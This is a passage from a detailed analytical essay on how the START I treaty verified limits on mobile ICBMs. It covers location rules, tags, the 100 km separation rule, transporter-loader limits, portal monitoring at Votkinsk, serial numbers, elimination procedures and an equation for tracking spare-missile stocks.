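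Once workers had attached the nozzle, through which the exhaust escapes, the motor was closer to being a missile and was allowed in fewer places. It could be only at a missile factory or a test location. Under Article V, except for exhibitions, it could not leave the factory until workers had built it into something the treaty counted as a missile.

Suppose a government wants to assemble 20 uncounted missiles at a hidden plant. It has to bring in 20 first-stage motors, attach the nozzles, join the stages, load the missiles into canisters and take them to a hiding place. If the treaty restricted only missiles, the other side could not object until the plant had produced one. Under paragraph 10, the government breaks the treaty when the first motor arrives. A defector's tip or a well-timed inspection can therefore expose the scheme months earlier, and a single motor is enough evidence. Restricting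 first-stage motors makes sense because a missile cannot fly without its first stage, and the treaty counts the first stage when missiles are kept in stages.

The rule did not limit the number of motors, and inspectors had no right to visit motor production and test sites, although they could watch the exits of the missile factories. A government could therefore have built up a legal surplus of motors and moved them to a hidden plant in a crisis. Motors without nozzles could also travel between the listed places. The 30-day limit did not cover them because the annex's definition of transit does not include motors, so a motor on a railcar was much weaker evidence of a violation than a motor in a barn.

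Paragraph 10 also left out liquid-fueled missiles. This made no difference at the time because neither side had a liquid-fueled mobile ICBM, according to the Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the agreed statements.

### Why one sighting is enough

Mobile weapons are hard to count even when inspectors can visit every site. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin, 1989) describes inspectors who find 30 missiles at one site in January, 40 at a second in June and 50 at a third in December. The counts add up to 120, but there may be only 50 missiles if the owner moved the same ones from site to site. If the limit were 100, the inspectors could prove a violation only by visiting all three sites at the same time.

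To prove by counting alone that a side had broken START I's ceiling, the other side would have had to see at least 251 spare missiles and show that it had not counted any of them twice. Satellites are badly suited to this because an image may show a canister's type but cannot distinguish that canister from others of the same type. An image does show where the canister is, and proving a breach of a location rule requires only that and confirmation that the canister holds a real missile. This advantage is large because satellites and other remote sensors provide most of the information that the United States and Russia use to check compliance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011).

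A hypothetical case shows how much easier detection becomes. Suppose one side hides 50 missiles at unlisted places, and the other side has a 5 percent chance each year of seeing any given one. If the sightings are independent, the chance that all 50 escape notice in a year is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent, so the chance of at least one sighting is about 92 percent.

On average, the other side would see two or three of the 50 each year. If the treaty only capped the number of missiles, these sightings would not prove a violation, because the owner could say the missiles were among its permitted 250. A rule on where missiles may be kept would make each one a violation.

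Smaller violations are harder to catch. With ten hidden missiles, the chance of a sighting is about 40 percent within one year and 79 percent within three. This is less worrying because Fetter and Garwin report general agreement that a hidden stock matters militarily only if it is a sizable fraction of the permitted one, and ten missiles are 4 percent of the permitted 250. But the type of missile matters as well as the number, since ten SS-24s could carry 100 warheads.

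Sighting a spare missile in the wrong place shows that its owner has broken the location rule, but not that the owner has more than 250 spares. A government with only 100 spares would break the rule by leaving one in an undeclared shed, yet it would still be far below the limit.

### Missiles hidden together

The 92 percent figure is based on the assumption that finding one missile does not change the chance of finding the others. That is reasonable if the owner scatters them across the country but wrong if all 50 are in one tunnel, because the other side will then find either all of them or none. If the tunnel has a 5 percent chance of discovery each year, so does the whole stock. The table keeps the chance at 5 percent for each hiding place and changes only the number of places.

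| Hiding places | Missiles at each | Chance of discovery within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 92% |
| 10 | 5 | 40% |
| 5 | 10 | 23% |
| 1 | 50 | 5% |

The average number of missiles seen per year is 2.5 in every row. When the missiles are together, many years have no sightings and an occasional year has 50.

Fetter and Garwin make the same assumption in an example. They suppose that 100 illegal missiles are in a deployment area, and that each inspection covers 1 percent of the area with a 20 percent chance of finding any given missile in that part. Four inspections a year would then have an 80 percent chance of exposing the violation within two years. That figure is right if the missiles are spread out. If all 100 are in the same 1 percent of the area, inspectors who search that part will almost certainly find one, but there is only about an 8 percent chance that any of the eight inspections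 will cover it.

A government that wants to cheat will therefore keep its hidden missiles together, although this has drawbacks. A site for 50 missiles needs guards, heavy transport and maintenance crews, and one defector or accident can expose the whole stock. Using one building gives the other side only one building to notice, but if the missiles arrive in 50 separate deliveries, it still has 50 chances to notice a delivery. The chance that a single large site will be discovered is probably above 5 percent and well below 92 percent, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how well the owner hides things.

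Extra years of watching may also help less than the formula implies, because a tunnel missed last year is probably well hidden and will be just as hard to find next year.

### An excess inside a declared site

A location rule makes violations much easier to prove, but it can't replace a count because it doesn't limit the number of missiles. START I used both for spare mobile ICBMs. For spare silo missiles, it restricted storage to the listed places but set no ceiling, so the owner could decide how many to keep.

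The same would have been true of mobile missiles without the ceiling. Suppose a side declares 250 spares, 50 at each of five depots, then secretly adds ten to each depot. It now has 300, all in permitted places. Satellites could watch the surrounding countryside indefinitely without finding a violation, because the extra missiles are under the depots' roofs.

Only a count at the depots can expose this, but inspectors need not count all 300 missiles. If the owner has declared a number for each site, inspectors can find a discrepancy in one visit, for example by counting 60 missiles at a depot declared to hold 50. The location rule makes such counts practical because inspectors have to check only a short list of sites instead of an entire country. Storing missiles anywhere else would break the location rule itself.

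The treaty allowed missiles at space launch facilities but gave inspectors no right to visit them. Article IV limited the risk by allowing no more missiles at each facility than it had launchers, and no more than 20 launchers across all such facilities unless the two sides agreed otherwise.

### Tags

Researchers had proposed tagging missiles so that a single sighting could prove a violation even inside a declared site. The monitoring side would make one tag for each permitted weapon, and every weapon would have to carry one. As Fetter and Garwin put it, this turns a numerical limit into a ban on untagged items. If there were 250 tags, a 251st missile would have none and would be illegal anywhere. A location rule works similarly, using the missile's location instead of a tag, but a country can make an extra missile comply with that rule by moving it into a depot.

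An example in *Tags* (Fetter and Garwin 1990) shows how much easier it is to detect cheating when the owner cannot copy the tags. A country is allowed 20,000 tanks at 50 sites and secretly adds 10 percent more, painted with numbers that other tanks already have. Inspectors visit two sites a week and check a tenth of the tanks at each. They can prove cheating only by finding the same number twice, which has about a 1.4 percent chance of happening each week, or 50 percent over a year. If the owner cannot copy the tags, inspectors can recognize any extra tank as illegal on sight, and one visit to one site has a 98 percent chance of exposing the violation. Similarly, inspectors can prove a breach of a location rule with a single sighting but must compare many sightings to prove a breach of a counting rule.

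Missiles are harder to tag than tanks. Fetter and Garwin thought a tag probably could not stay on the missile itself because it would affect the missile's aerodynamics. The alternative was to tag the canister, but the owner could then use one tagged canister to move a series of illegal missiles. They suggested seals or acoustic sensors to show whether anyone had opened the canister, and a rule that crews could remove missiles only at designated repair depots with inspectors at the gates.

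A tag also must not reveal a mobile missile's location, since an attacker could aim at a radio beacon. This concern is much weaker for spare missiles in declared depots. START I relied on serial numbers for mobile missiles rather than on such tags.

DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, revived the "Buddy Tag", a tag that is separate from the weapon. Sandia National Laboratories first proposed it in the early 1990s for cases where the owner objects to attached tags as unsafe or intrusive. Inspectors arrive at short notice to check that the tag and weapon are paired.

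None of these methods finds a missile that the other side never sees. In slides titled *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept*, Glaser, DeLand and colleagues (2016) wrote that there was "no silver bullet" for covert warheads outside the verification system. But tags make a hidden stock more expensive. An untagged missile cannot pass through a declared factory, repair plant or test range without risking exposure, so its owner needs a second, secret set of these facilities. A location rule does not have this effect by itself. A crew could bring a hidden missile into a declared depot for repair and take a declared one away without changing the number there.

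Fetter and Garwin also doubted that inspectors would ever find the single illegal missile on which the argument depends. The owner controls access to the site and, if it had an untagged missile there, would rather invent reasons to delay the inspection than let anyone see it. They expected the other side to have to act on weaker evidence, such as a refused visit or a convoy leaving just before the inspectors arrived. They also worried that if an untagged missile were such clear proof of cheating, other countries might accept nothing less.

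## Keeping spare missiles away from launchers

START I allowed four kinds of site to hold both spare missiles and empty launchers, and a spare missile is dangerous if there is an empty launcher next to it. The treaty therefore limited how many spares a base could keep, how close other missile storage sites could be to launchers, and how many vehicles could load a missile in the field. These rules did not reduce the permitted reserve of 250 missiles, but they made it slower to use.

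### The ban on rapid reload

Article V forbids each side to conduct rapid reload, or to produce, test or deploy systems for it. The annex of definitions, published by the U.S. State Department, defines rapid reload as reloading a silo in less than 12 hours, or a mobile launcher in less than four hours, after the previous missile leaves the launcher. The ban does not cover slower reloading.

The Hudson Institute's *Does New START Fumble Reloads and Rail-Mobile ICBMs*, a critique of START I's successor, notes that Soviet strategists prepared to decontaminate and reload silos over a few days. START I's 12-hour minimum for reloading silos would have allowed that. The paper also describes the SS-25 as apparently reloadable, and treats the four-hour minimum for mobile launchers as a sign that quick reloading was a recognized possibility. That minimum is weak evidence of an actual capability, because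 START I also banned weapons that neither side had, such as missile launchers on the seabed.

A ban on rapid reloading is hard to enforce by itself. To prove a breach in peacetime, the other side would have to see one missile leave a launcher and another go on within four hours, and in a war the proof would come too late. According to the commentary republished by the Federation of American Scientists, several other rules in Articles IV and V support the ban. They cover things that satellites and inspectors can check more easily, such as the location of a depot or the number of missiles at a base.

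### Where deployed launchers could operate

Article VI confined launchers to set areas, because a minimum distance between missiles and launchers means little if the launchers can go anywhere. According to the State Department's text, each side had to base its deployed road-mobile launchers in restricted areas of no more than 5 square kilometers. Each area could hold up to ten launchers, all for the same type of missile. The shelters inside could not have room for more launchers than were declared there. Otherwise, a base with nine declared launchers and 12 garages could have hidden three more launchers in the empty garages.

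The restricted areas had to be inside a deployment area of no more than 125,000 square kilometers, nearly three times the size of Denmark. Each deployment area could contain only one base. Any number of launchers could move around the deployment area for training, maintenance or testing, but they could leave it only to relocate to another declared site or during an operational dispersal, a crisis measure. Relocations could take up to 25 days. No more than 15 percent of the road launchers, or five if that was greater, could be outside restricted areas for relocation at once. For the 288 SS-25 launchers in service in September 1990, the limit would have been 43.

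Each side had to base its rail launchers in garrisons and could have up to seven of them. A garrison could have up to five parking sites for trains and two rail entrances, and no track inside it could be more than 20 km from an entrance. Trains on training trips could travel anywhere on the national network, so the treaty allowed no more than half of a side's rail launchers to be on such trips at once. With 33 rail launchers in 1990, the Soviet Union could have had 16 out, enough for five full trains of three.

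### Two missiles and two launchers at a base

The maintenance facility of a mobile missile base could hold up to two spare missiles and two nondeployed launchers of each type based there, and crews had to store the missiles and launchers separately. According to the commentary, the limits prevent a quick addition to the deployed force, and separate storage ensures that the launchers really are nondeployed. Article IV sets no minimum distance between the missiles and the launchers, so storing them in two buildings at the same facility would apparently have been enough.

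Under Article III, any mobile launcher beyond the permitted two counts as holding a deployed missile as soon as it arrives at the maintenance facility, which makes the launcher limit harder to evade. A third SS-24 launcher, even if empty, would therefore have added ten warheads to the Soviet total.

If a base had 36 launchers for one type of missile and two spare missiles, it could reload two launchers, or about 6 percent, from its own stock after firing all 36 missiles. The 288 SS-25 launchers in service in 1990 would have filled eight such bases, with 16 spares among them. Any other spares would have had to come from elsewhere.

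Two spare missiles could reload a larger share of the remaining launchers if an attack had already destroyed most of them. Podvig's reading of the Soviet plans implies that about one in five road launchers would have survived a surprise attack, or seven of the 36, and two spares could reload more than a quarter of those. But the maintenance facility is at a known location, so the attack would probably have destroyed the spares too. The limit of two therefore matters most when the owner fires first, while its bases are intact.

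### The 100 km rule

Larger stocks of missiles had to be kept farther away, at a distance of at least 100 km under paragraph 11 of Article IV.

| Site | What it could hold | What had to be at least 100 km away |
|---|---|---|
| Missile factory, repair plant, depot, loading facility or elimination site | Spare missiles, plus launchers at loading facilities | For the same missile type: deployment areas, rail and silo bases, test ranges, and launcher factories, repair plants and depots. For any type: training facilities with nondeployed mobile launchers |
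| Launcher factory, repair plant or depot | Nondeployed launchers | Mobile missile bases and test ranges for the same missile type |
| Test range or space launch site | Missiles and launchers | Deployment areas, rail bases and silo bases for any missile type |
| Training facility | Nondeployed launchers | Test ranges |

For road-mobile missiles, the distance is measured from the edge of the deployment area. If it were measured from the base, a launcher on patrol could legally have parked beside a depot. Measuring from the edge also puts most launchers well over 100 km from the stored missiles. A circular deployment area of the maximum size has a radius of about 200 km, so a launcher at its center would be at least 300 km from the nearest depot storing its type of missile. In the patrol areas of 40,000 to 50,000 square kilometers that the Soviet Union used, that minimum would be about 210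 to 225 km.

If a missile convoy averages 20 to 40 km/h, it needs 2.5 to 5 hours to cover the shortest permitted distance, 100 km, one way. At 25 km/h the drive alone takes four hours, while at 40 km/h the crew has 90 minutes left to load the missile before the four-hour line. Roads are rarely straight, so the real drive would usually be longer.

Planning can shorten the delay, however. If the launcher and the convoy meet halfway, each covers 50 km in 1.25 to 2.5 hours. The four hours start only when the first missile leaves the launcher, so a convoy that set out earlier and is waiting nearby would reduce the delay to the loading time. The 100 km rule therefore slows a reload that starts from the depot after the first launch, but it cannot ensure that every reload takes more than four hours.

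For existing sites, most of the rule applied only to missiles and launchers of the same type. An SS-24 depot could be next to an SS-25 deployment area, on the assumption that SS-25 launchers could not fire SS-24s. The two sides accepted in the treaty's 16th *Agreed Statement* that every existing launcher could fire only its declared type of missile. But according to the Federation of American Scientists' commentary, the treaty had no standard for judging this and no procedure for checking it. The rule was stricter for new depots holding silo missiles, which had to be 100 km from every silo base, whatever the base's missile type. Some former depots for intermediate-range missiles were exempt.

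The rule was weaker for trains because the required distance was measured from the rail base, and a train on a training trip could be far from its base. Such a train could not enter an SS-24 depot, but it could legally stop on an ordinary line a few kilometers away.

### Transporter-loaders

In the annex of definitions, a transporter-loader is a vehicle that can carry an assembled mobile missile and load it directly onto a launcher away from the places where spare missiles may be kept. A crew could use one to reload a launcher in the field.

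Article IV limited each side to 30 transporter-loaders, the vehicles that carry a missile to a launcher and load it. Each side could keep no more than two for each missile type at a deployment area or test range, and no more than six elsewhere. Article V allowed transporter-loaders only for road-mobile missiles with one warhead, which in the Soviet force meant the SS-25, and so banned them for rail-mobile missiles. The rule on distance between spare missiles and launchers was weak for trains, and the ban partly made up for this because no vehicle could lawfully carry a missile from an SS-24 depot to a train parked nearby and load it there.

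The small number of vehicles could delay reloading more than the distance does. Suppose the base with 36 launchers has used its two spares and is reloading the other 34 launchers from a depot 100 km away. If each of its two transporter-loaders carries one missile at a time, each has to make 17 deliveries. At 20 to 40 km/h, the driving alone takes about 82 to 165 hours, or three and a half to seven days.

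A commander who needed to reload quickly would probably send the launchers to the depot rather than have missiles brought to them. Each launcher would have to drive the 100 km only once before reloading, and crews could use the depot's own cranes, which the limit on transporter-loaders does not cover. The limit therefore prevents fast reloading at scattered field positions, where launchers are hardest to find, but does much less to slow reloading at a surviving depot.

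### Test ranges, space launch sites and training facilities

Test ranges need both missiles and launchers because crews fire missiles there. Each side could at first keep up to 35 missiles at its ranges. If all 35 had been at one range beside the base with 36 launchers, that base would have had 37 spare missiles within easy reach instead of two. The commentary concludes that, without a minimum distance between ranges and bases, these stocks would have severely undercut the limits at bases.

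Space launch sites could hold up to 20 missiles in total, so they posed the same problem on a smaller scale. Article IV required these sites and the test ranges to be at least 100 km from silo bases, rail bases and deployment areas, regardless of missile type.

Deployed launchers could still go to a test range, but no more than three road launchers and three rail launchers could be at one range at a time. Those that still counted as deployed could stay for no more than 45 days.

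Training facilities had real launchers loaded only with training models, and the spare missiles were kept at depots that had no launchers. If the two had been close together, crews could have quickly replaced the models with real missiles and added up to 40 launchers to the force. The 100 km between them made such a swap slower and easier to detect.

Training facilities also had to be 100 km from test ranges, so that their launchers could not easily use the ranges' missiles. This rule probably prevented less, because a side with its full allowance of 20 mobile test launchers could already have used them for 20 of the 35 missiles allowed at the ranges. That left at most 15 for the training launchers, and only five after seven years, when the missile limit fell to 25.

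Paragraph 11 does not require any distance between a missile depot and a space launch site, which might have mobile launchers, or between a depot and a site for destroying launchers. In principle, a government could have kept launchers awaiting destruction next to a depot holding missiles that fit them, though those launchers would still have counted toward the limit of 110 nondeployed launchers.

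### Exceptions for existing Soviet sites

Three Soviet sites were already too close to other sites when Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty. Two were the missile depots at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha. The 14th of the *Agreed Statements* allowed them to be as little as 20 km from a deployment area if they were at least 60 km from any restricted area or maintenance facility of a road-mobile base.

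At the speeds assumed above, a convoy covers 20 km in 30 to 60 minutes and 60 km in 1.5 to 3 hours. Even at the slower speed, a convoy from 60 km away could reach the base's garages an hour before the four-hour mark, so distance did much less to support the rapid reload ban at these depots. The United States could still watch the depots, but it would have had less time to react if a convoy left.

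The third site was the training facility near the Plesetsk test range. Its launchers could reach the range's missiles quickly, but the 15th statement exempted it from the distance rule. A special limit of 12 launchers at the facility served as the safeguard instead.

The Federation of American Scientists' analysis of the statements describes all three sites as "grandfathered". The Soviet Union did not have to move them, but it could not reopen any that it eliminated under the treaty's procedures, so the number of exceptions could not grow. At least one site, Khrizolitovyy, was apparently still storing SS-27s in July 2009, near the end of the treaty's term.

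### Crises and cheating

In peacetime, keeping spare missiles away from launchers gives the other side time to see them being moved closer. A government that wants dozens of reloads near its launchers must bring them there by road or rail and notify the other side of transits between permitted sites. It violates the treaty once a third spare of the same type arrives at a maintenance facility. If it hides the missile in nearby woods instead, a single sighting can expose the violation.

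In a crisis, the treaty removes part of this warning. Article XIV lets either side declare an operational dispersal and send its forces out to protect them from attack. The seventh agreed statement limits this to crises in which a side considers it necessary for the survival of its forces, with the expectation that it will happen rarely. But the dispersing side decides when to start and stop, and it may suspend nearly all notifications and the other side's inspections, except for the permanent monitoring at missile factories.

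During a dispersal, road launchers may also leave their deployment areas, and one could lawfully drive to within a few kilometers of a depot. The limit of two spares at a base and the ban on rapid reload still apply, because neither side may suspend them. Away from the factories, however, the other side would have to check compliance mainly with satellites and other remote sensors, at the time when reloading mattered most. The negotiators accepted this because neither government would let verification endanger the survival of its forces.

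A government that decided to break the treaty could move 34 missiles into the deployment area before a war. Its crews would then need only the loading time between shots. The rules would help the other side only if it noticed the movement and responded before the first launch.

The separation requirement also does not constrain a launcher that the other side does not know about. The 100 km is measured between declared places, so a hidden launcher could be in a barn 5 km from a depot, 8 to 15 minutes away at convoy speed. The launcher would already violate the location rules, but the United States would have had to find it to know that. Otherwise, its best chance of noticing the breakout would have been to know how many missiles the depot should contain and to find some missing.

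## Recording production, movement and destruction

To know how many missiles a depot should contain, the inspecting country needed a record of every missile that could be there. Under START I, it built this record from the owner's notices and its own checks at factory exits and destruction sites. The notices went through Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in each capital joined by a permanent link, and the receiving center had an hour to acknowledge each one.

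### One missile from factory to destruction

The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Notifications* sets most of the deadlines. The table follows an SS-25 from the factory at Votkinsk into storage, onto a launcher and to an elimination site.

| Step | Notice or check | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The missile approaches the factory exit | An escort declares it to the other side's monitors, who can read its serial number | 30 minutes before it arrives |
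| It leaves the factory | The owner reports the new missile, its location and its serial number | Within 5 days |
| It arrives at a depot | The owner reports the route, dates, means of transport and serial number | Within 48 hours of arrival |
| It goes to a base and onto a launcher | The owner reports the journey, then the change in the base's numbers | Within 48 hours, then within 5 days |
| The launcher relocates to another base | The owner reports the departure, then the arrival and the serial number | 24 hours before, then within 48 hours |
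| It returns to a depot | The owner reports the journey | Within 48 hours of arrival |
| The owner plans to destroy it | The owner reports the place, date, method and serial number | 30 days before |
| Workers destroy it | Inspectors watch, and the owner reports the change | Within 5 days |

A spare missile could spend up to 30 days in transit, and its owner sent the transit notice only after it arrived. An SS-25 that left Votkinsk on March 1 had to reach its destination by March 31, and the notice was due by April 2. American monitors had seen the missile leave, so they knew when to expect the notice. For a journey between two depots, the owner supplied both the departure and arrival dates, and the other side could check them only if a satellite or an inspector saw the missile.

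Every six months, each side sent a complete new set of data. The first period began on January 1, 1995, so data current as of June 30 were due by July 30. The other side could compare the owner's new totals with all the separate notices sent since the last set. For retired types of mobile ICBM, a separate notice every three months gave the number of missiles at each site. The United States would therefore have known how many retired SS-25s to expect at a depot, even though the six-monthly data left them out.

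### Monitoring the factory exits

Portal monitoring, a permanent watch by the other side's inspectors at a factory's exits, began with the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, one of the banned missiles, and was still making the SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. American inspectors arrived in July 1988 to make sure no SS-20s were leaving among the SS-25s. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where a plant had made motors for the Pershing II, according to the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

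Under START I, monitors had to count legal missiles as well as look for illegal ones. The treaty allowed monitoring at two Soviet sites and one American site. The Soviet sites were Votkinsk and the Ukrainian city of Pavlograd, where workers assembled SS-24s. The American site was Promontory, Utah, where Thiokol made the Peacekeeper's first stage, which START I counted as the missile.

The United States began START monitoring at Votkinsk and Pavlograd in January 1995, but the monitoring at Pavlograd was short-lived. At Votkinsk, START monitoring overlapped with INF inspections until the latter ended on May 31, 2001, and a U.S. Department of Defense list includes a separate agreement on running both at once. Votkinsk remained important because it also made the SS-25's successor, the Topol-M (SS-27), as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes.

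### Why the mobile label brought monitors

Article XI gives each side the right to monitor factories that make mobile ICBMs, but not those that make only silo or submarine missiles. The number produced matters more for mobile missiles because an extra one might be fired from a hidden launcher.

Classifying the Peacekeeper as a mobile ICBM was alone enough to open the Promontory plant to monitoring, although the missile was based only in silos. A government that wanted to keep the option of making a silo missile mobile therefore had to accept foreign monitors at the factory.

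The owner of a new type of missile could wait to declare whether it was mobile until five days after the earliest of three events: the first test flight from a mobile launcher, the eighth from a fixed launcher, or the 20th missile's exit from the factory. If the factory had no monitors, up to 20 missiles could therefore leave before the right to monitor applied. Setting up a new monitoring post took longer still, because the U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* required 30 days' notice before the first team arrived. The other side would know of those early missiles mainly from the owner's notices.

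### What monitors could measure and open

A missile factory also sends out food waste, machine parts and ordinary freight, so the monitoring side first checked the size of whatever was leaving. The U.S. State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment* lists infrared beams, video cameras and measuring rods for screening vehicles. Anything too small to hold a missile could leave without further inspection, and a larger vehicle at a road exit had to go to the main portal. The monitoring side could also put equipment along the fence. The American list includes motion-detecting cameras, and the Soviet list includes a sensor cable that would signal a break and its location.

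Monitors could measure a large vehicle, weigh it or look inside. The escort chose which method they used first, and the factory's owner supplied the scales. If one check did not rule out a missile, the monitors could use another. Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring*, what they could do with a canister depended on what the escort said was in it.

If the escort declared the canister full, monitors could look at the outside, measure it at places the escort chose and read its serial number, but they could not open it. If the escort declared it empty, the factory had to show that it was, by taking off an end cap, removing the contents or letting the monitors take an image with equipment that would not damage the contents. The stricter rule for empty canisters makes sense because a missile hidden in one would escape the count, whereas a canister declared full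 already adds a missile to the owner's total.

The same procedures covered smaller loopholes. At factories for mobile missiles with multiple warheads, such as the one at Pavlograd, monitors could check vehicles and containers up to five times a year for first-stage motors with nozzles attached, which were not allowed to leave separately. The parties also agreed that a railcar leaving the factory only to turn around could go without inspection if two monitors went with it and nobody unloaded anything.

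### Serial numbers

Each mobile missile had a "unique identifier", a non-repeating production number. The owner applied it with its own technology, so it was similar to a car's chassis number, whereas Fetter and Garwin wanted tags that the owner could not copy. Inspectors could still detect a copied number if they found it on two missiles.

Under the U.S. State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, canister missiles that existed when Bush and Gorbachev signed the treaty had an identifying number only on the canister. Missiles that left the factory later had one number on the canister and another on the first stage. The owner had to report which two numbers belonged together and could not change them.

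The second number makes it harder to swap the contents of a canister. Suppose a crew secretly removes a missile from an old canister, hides it, and sends the canister to an elimination site with a dummy inside. The canister's number would match the record, so inspectors would have to detect the dummy by other means. With a newer missile, they could also check the first-stage number, but only if it was visible from outside or workers took the missile out during its destruction. The swap would be difficult even without that check, because the dummy would have to burn or explode like a missile full of solid fuel.

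The numbers were confidential. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 1 to Notification Protocol* lists the notices containing them as non-releasable, so researchers outside the two governments cannot reconstruct the history of individual missiles.

### How a missile left the count

A test launch was the easiest way of removing a missile from the count to verify. The owner had to give notice under a 1988 agreement on missile launches, and the flight was hard to hide. Afterwards the owner handed over recordings of the missile's radio transmissions, under Article X in the State Department's text. Firing a missile's motors on a ground stand could also remove it from the count.

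Destroying a missile took more work. *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, a US government commentary, describes the procedure for mobile missiles:

1. The owner removes the reentry vehicles, which carry the warheads, and may remove certain other parts before inspectors arrive.
2. Inspectors measure the missile or its canister and read the serial number. If they still cannot identify the type, the owner has to help, for example by letting them look through a hatch or an opening cut in the canister.
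3. Workers burn or blow up the stages, or remove the solid fuel by liquefying it.
4. They crush, flatten, cut up or blow up the nozzles, motor cases and other listed parts, and destroy the canister.
5. The leader of the inspection team confirms in a report what the team saw, but the inspecting government decides later whether the owner complied.

Soviet negotiators said their solid-fuel missiles were dangerous outside their canisters, which is one reason inspectors could not insist on having them removed every time. The owner could keep any part the elimination procedure did not list, including the warheads. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviets had cut pieces off SS-23 launchers to eliminate them, then welded sections back onto some of the vehicles, so START I banned reattaching the pieces cut from mobile launchers.

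The United States and Russia never agreed on what destroying a Peacekeeper involved. In statements from December 2000, published with the U.S. State Department's *Attachment to the Statement by the United States Representative* (1995), the United States argued that the procedure applied only to the first stage, since the treaty counted that stage as the missile. Russia insisted that it applied to the complete missile. The American reading follows the counting rule closely, but it would have let the United States keep the upper stages. The parties agreed that Ukraine could destroy its SS-24s in phases, and the United States stressed that this changed only the timing and order of the steps.

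After the treaty was signed, an owner could also put up to 20 missiles on static display, usually as museum exhibits, if it gave 30 days' notice. Once it reported that a missile was ready, the other side had 30 days to inspect it.

A missile could also leave the count through an accident. The owner had to report the lost missile's approximate or assumed location and, if known, what had happened. Such a report is weaker evidence that a missile is gone than a launch or a supervised burning, and the other party would have questioned repeated losses.

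### Emptied canisters

The Soviet side had to destroy the canisters left over from test launches, so that nobody could mistake them for spares or refill them. Workers did this in the open at the launch site, or at an elimination site. If the Soviet side moved a canister before destroying it, it had to send a transit notice, as it would for a missile. Workers could cut a one-piece canister in half or into three pieces, crush it, flatten it or blow it up. According to *START I -- Article by Article Legal Analysis*, inspectors had no right to watch. Instead, the heads of the two delegations exchanged letters on how to verify the destruction. According to the US government's commentary on the treaty text, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, the letters set out procedures to help show that the canisters held no missiles.

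### The stock equation

The notices can be combined into a simple equation for the number of spare missiles:

**S₁ = S₀ + P + R − D − T − E**

S₀ is the number of spare missiles at the start of the period, and S₁ is the number at the end. P is the number of new missiles that leave the factory. R is the number of missiles that return from launchers to storage, and D is the number that go from storage to launchers. T is the number used in tests, and E is the number that the owner destroys, puts on display or loses.

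Suppose a side starts with 200 spares. During the year, 40 new missiles leave the factory, 25 of them replace older missiles on launchers, the 25 older missiles go into storage, and crews test-fire 10. The result is:

200 + 40 + 25 − 25 − 10 − 0 = 230

The replacements do not change the total, because each missile loaded onto a launcher takes the place of one that goes into storage. The stock grows by 30, the number of missiles produced minus the number used in test launches. A second such year would bring it to 260, so the owner would have to destroy at least ten missiles to stay within the limit of 250.

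The owner cannot wait until the end of the second year to start destroying missiles. If the stock grows steadily, it reaches the limit of 250 about eight months into that year, and the owner has to announce the first destruction 30 days beforehand. Ten extra test launches that year would make destruction unnecessary. From the third year on, the owner must destroy 30 missiles a year, build fewer or launch more.

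The other side could not check every term equally well. Its monitors counted P at the factory, its satellites could detect the launches in T, and its inspectors watched most of E. For R and D, the movements between storage and launchers, it relied mainly on the owner's notices. It could avoid that problem by adding deployed and spare missiles together. If N is the total number of missiles, these movements cancel out:

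**N₁ = N₀ + P − T − E**

If the side in the example also has 300 deployed missiles, its total rises from 500 to 530 in the first year. To hide a missile that left a monitored factory, it would have to fake a launch or a destruction, or leave the total one short. It could still misreport how many of the 530 were spares, but it would then also have to misreport the number deployed, which satellites could check by counting launchers.

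### How errors and cheating would show

Suppose the equation gives 230 spares but the owner's next update lists 233. The owner may have forgotten to report three missiles that came back from launchers, or it may have added three that never passed a monitored exit. Serial numbers help distinguish the two. If the extra missiles have numbers from the list of deployed missiles, the owner probably missed a notice. If the numbers are new, the owner has to explain where the missiles came from.

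A government might also hide a declared missile and put an undeclared one in its place without changing the depot's total. An inspector who read the new missile's serial number would find that it was not in the records, unless the government had copied the old missile's number onto it.

Inspectors can also use a missile's number to check its reported location. If they find the missile at a different depot from the one in the last notice, the owner has either failed to report a move or reported a false location, unless the missile arrived within the past 48 hours. The owner has that long after arrival to send the transit notice.

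A late arrival would be easiest to detect for a missile that the monitors had seen leave the factory. If no arrival notice came within 32 days, either the missile was overdue or the owner had failed to report its arrival. Even if all 40 new missiles in the example took the full 30 days to reach storage, only about three would be in transit at any time, so ten missing arrivals would be hard to explain as normal transit.

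Discrepancies in the records could have innocent explanations. Russian inspectors once noticed a Poseidon submarine missile at the Washington Navy Yard museum that was missing from the list of displays. In December 1995, the United States explained that it was an inert mock-up, there since 1980, which it had left off the list by accident, and promised to include it in the next update. Because the item was harmless and still there to examine, its omission was much easier to explain than a missing live missile would be.

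### What the records could not reveal

The stock equation tracks only changes, so it can balance every year even if the starting number is wrong. If an owner declares 200 spares, hides 30 more in a tunnel, and adds a net 30 during the first year, the recorded stock will be 230 but the true stock will be 260. Production, launches and destruction all match the records, so the 30-missile error remains however long monitors watch the factory.

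Each side supplied the starting count of its own mobile missiles. Within 30 days of the treaty's entry into force, it had to list the serial number and location of every one. Inspectors could check whether the listed missiles existed, but they could not tell from the list whether a side had left any out.

This problem was worse for the ten-warhead SS-24 than for the SS-25. American monitors had been at Votkinsk since 1988, so by the time START I took effect the United States had observed SS-25s leaving the plant for more than six years, though it still lacked a count of those made earlier. Monitoring at Pavlograd began only in January 1995, so no American monitors had counted the 89 SS-24s in service in 1990, or any spares, as they left the factory.

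Old factory records might have reduced the uncertainty about past production if the two sides had exchanged them, but the notification rules required data only on missiles that existed when the treaty took effect. US intelligence could estimate past production itself, but with the uncertainty that had worried the negotiators in 1989. If that uncertainty was 50 missiles, an exact count of later production could not reduce it.

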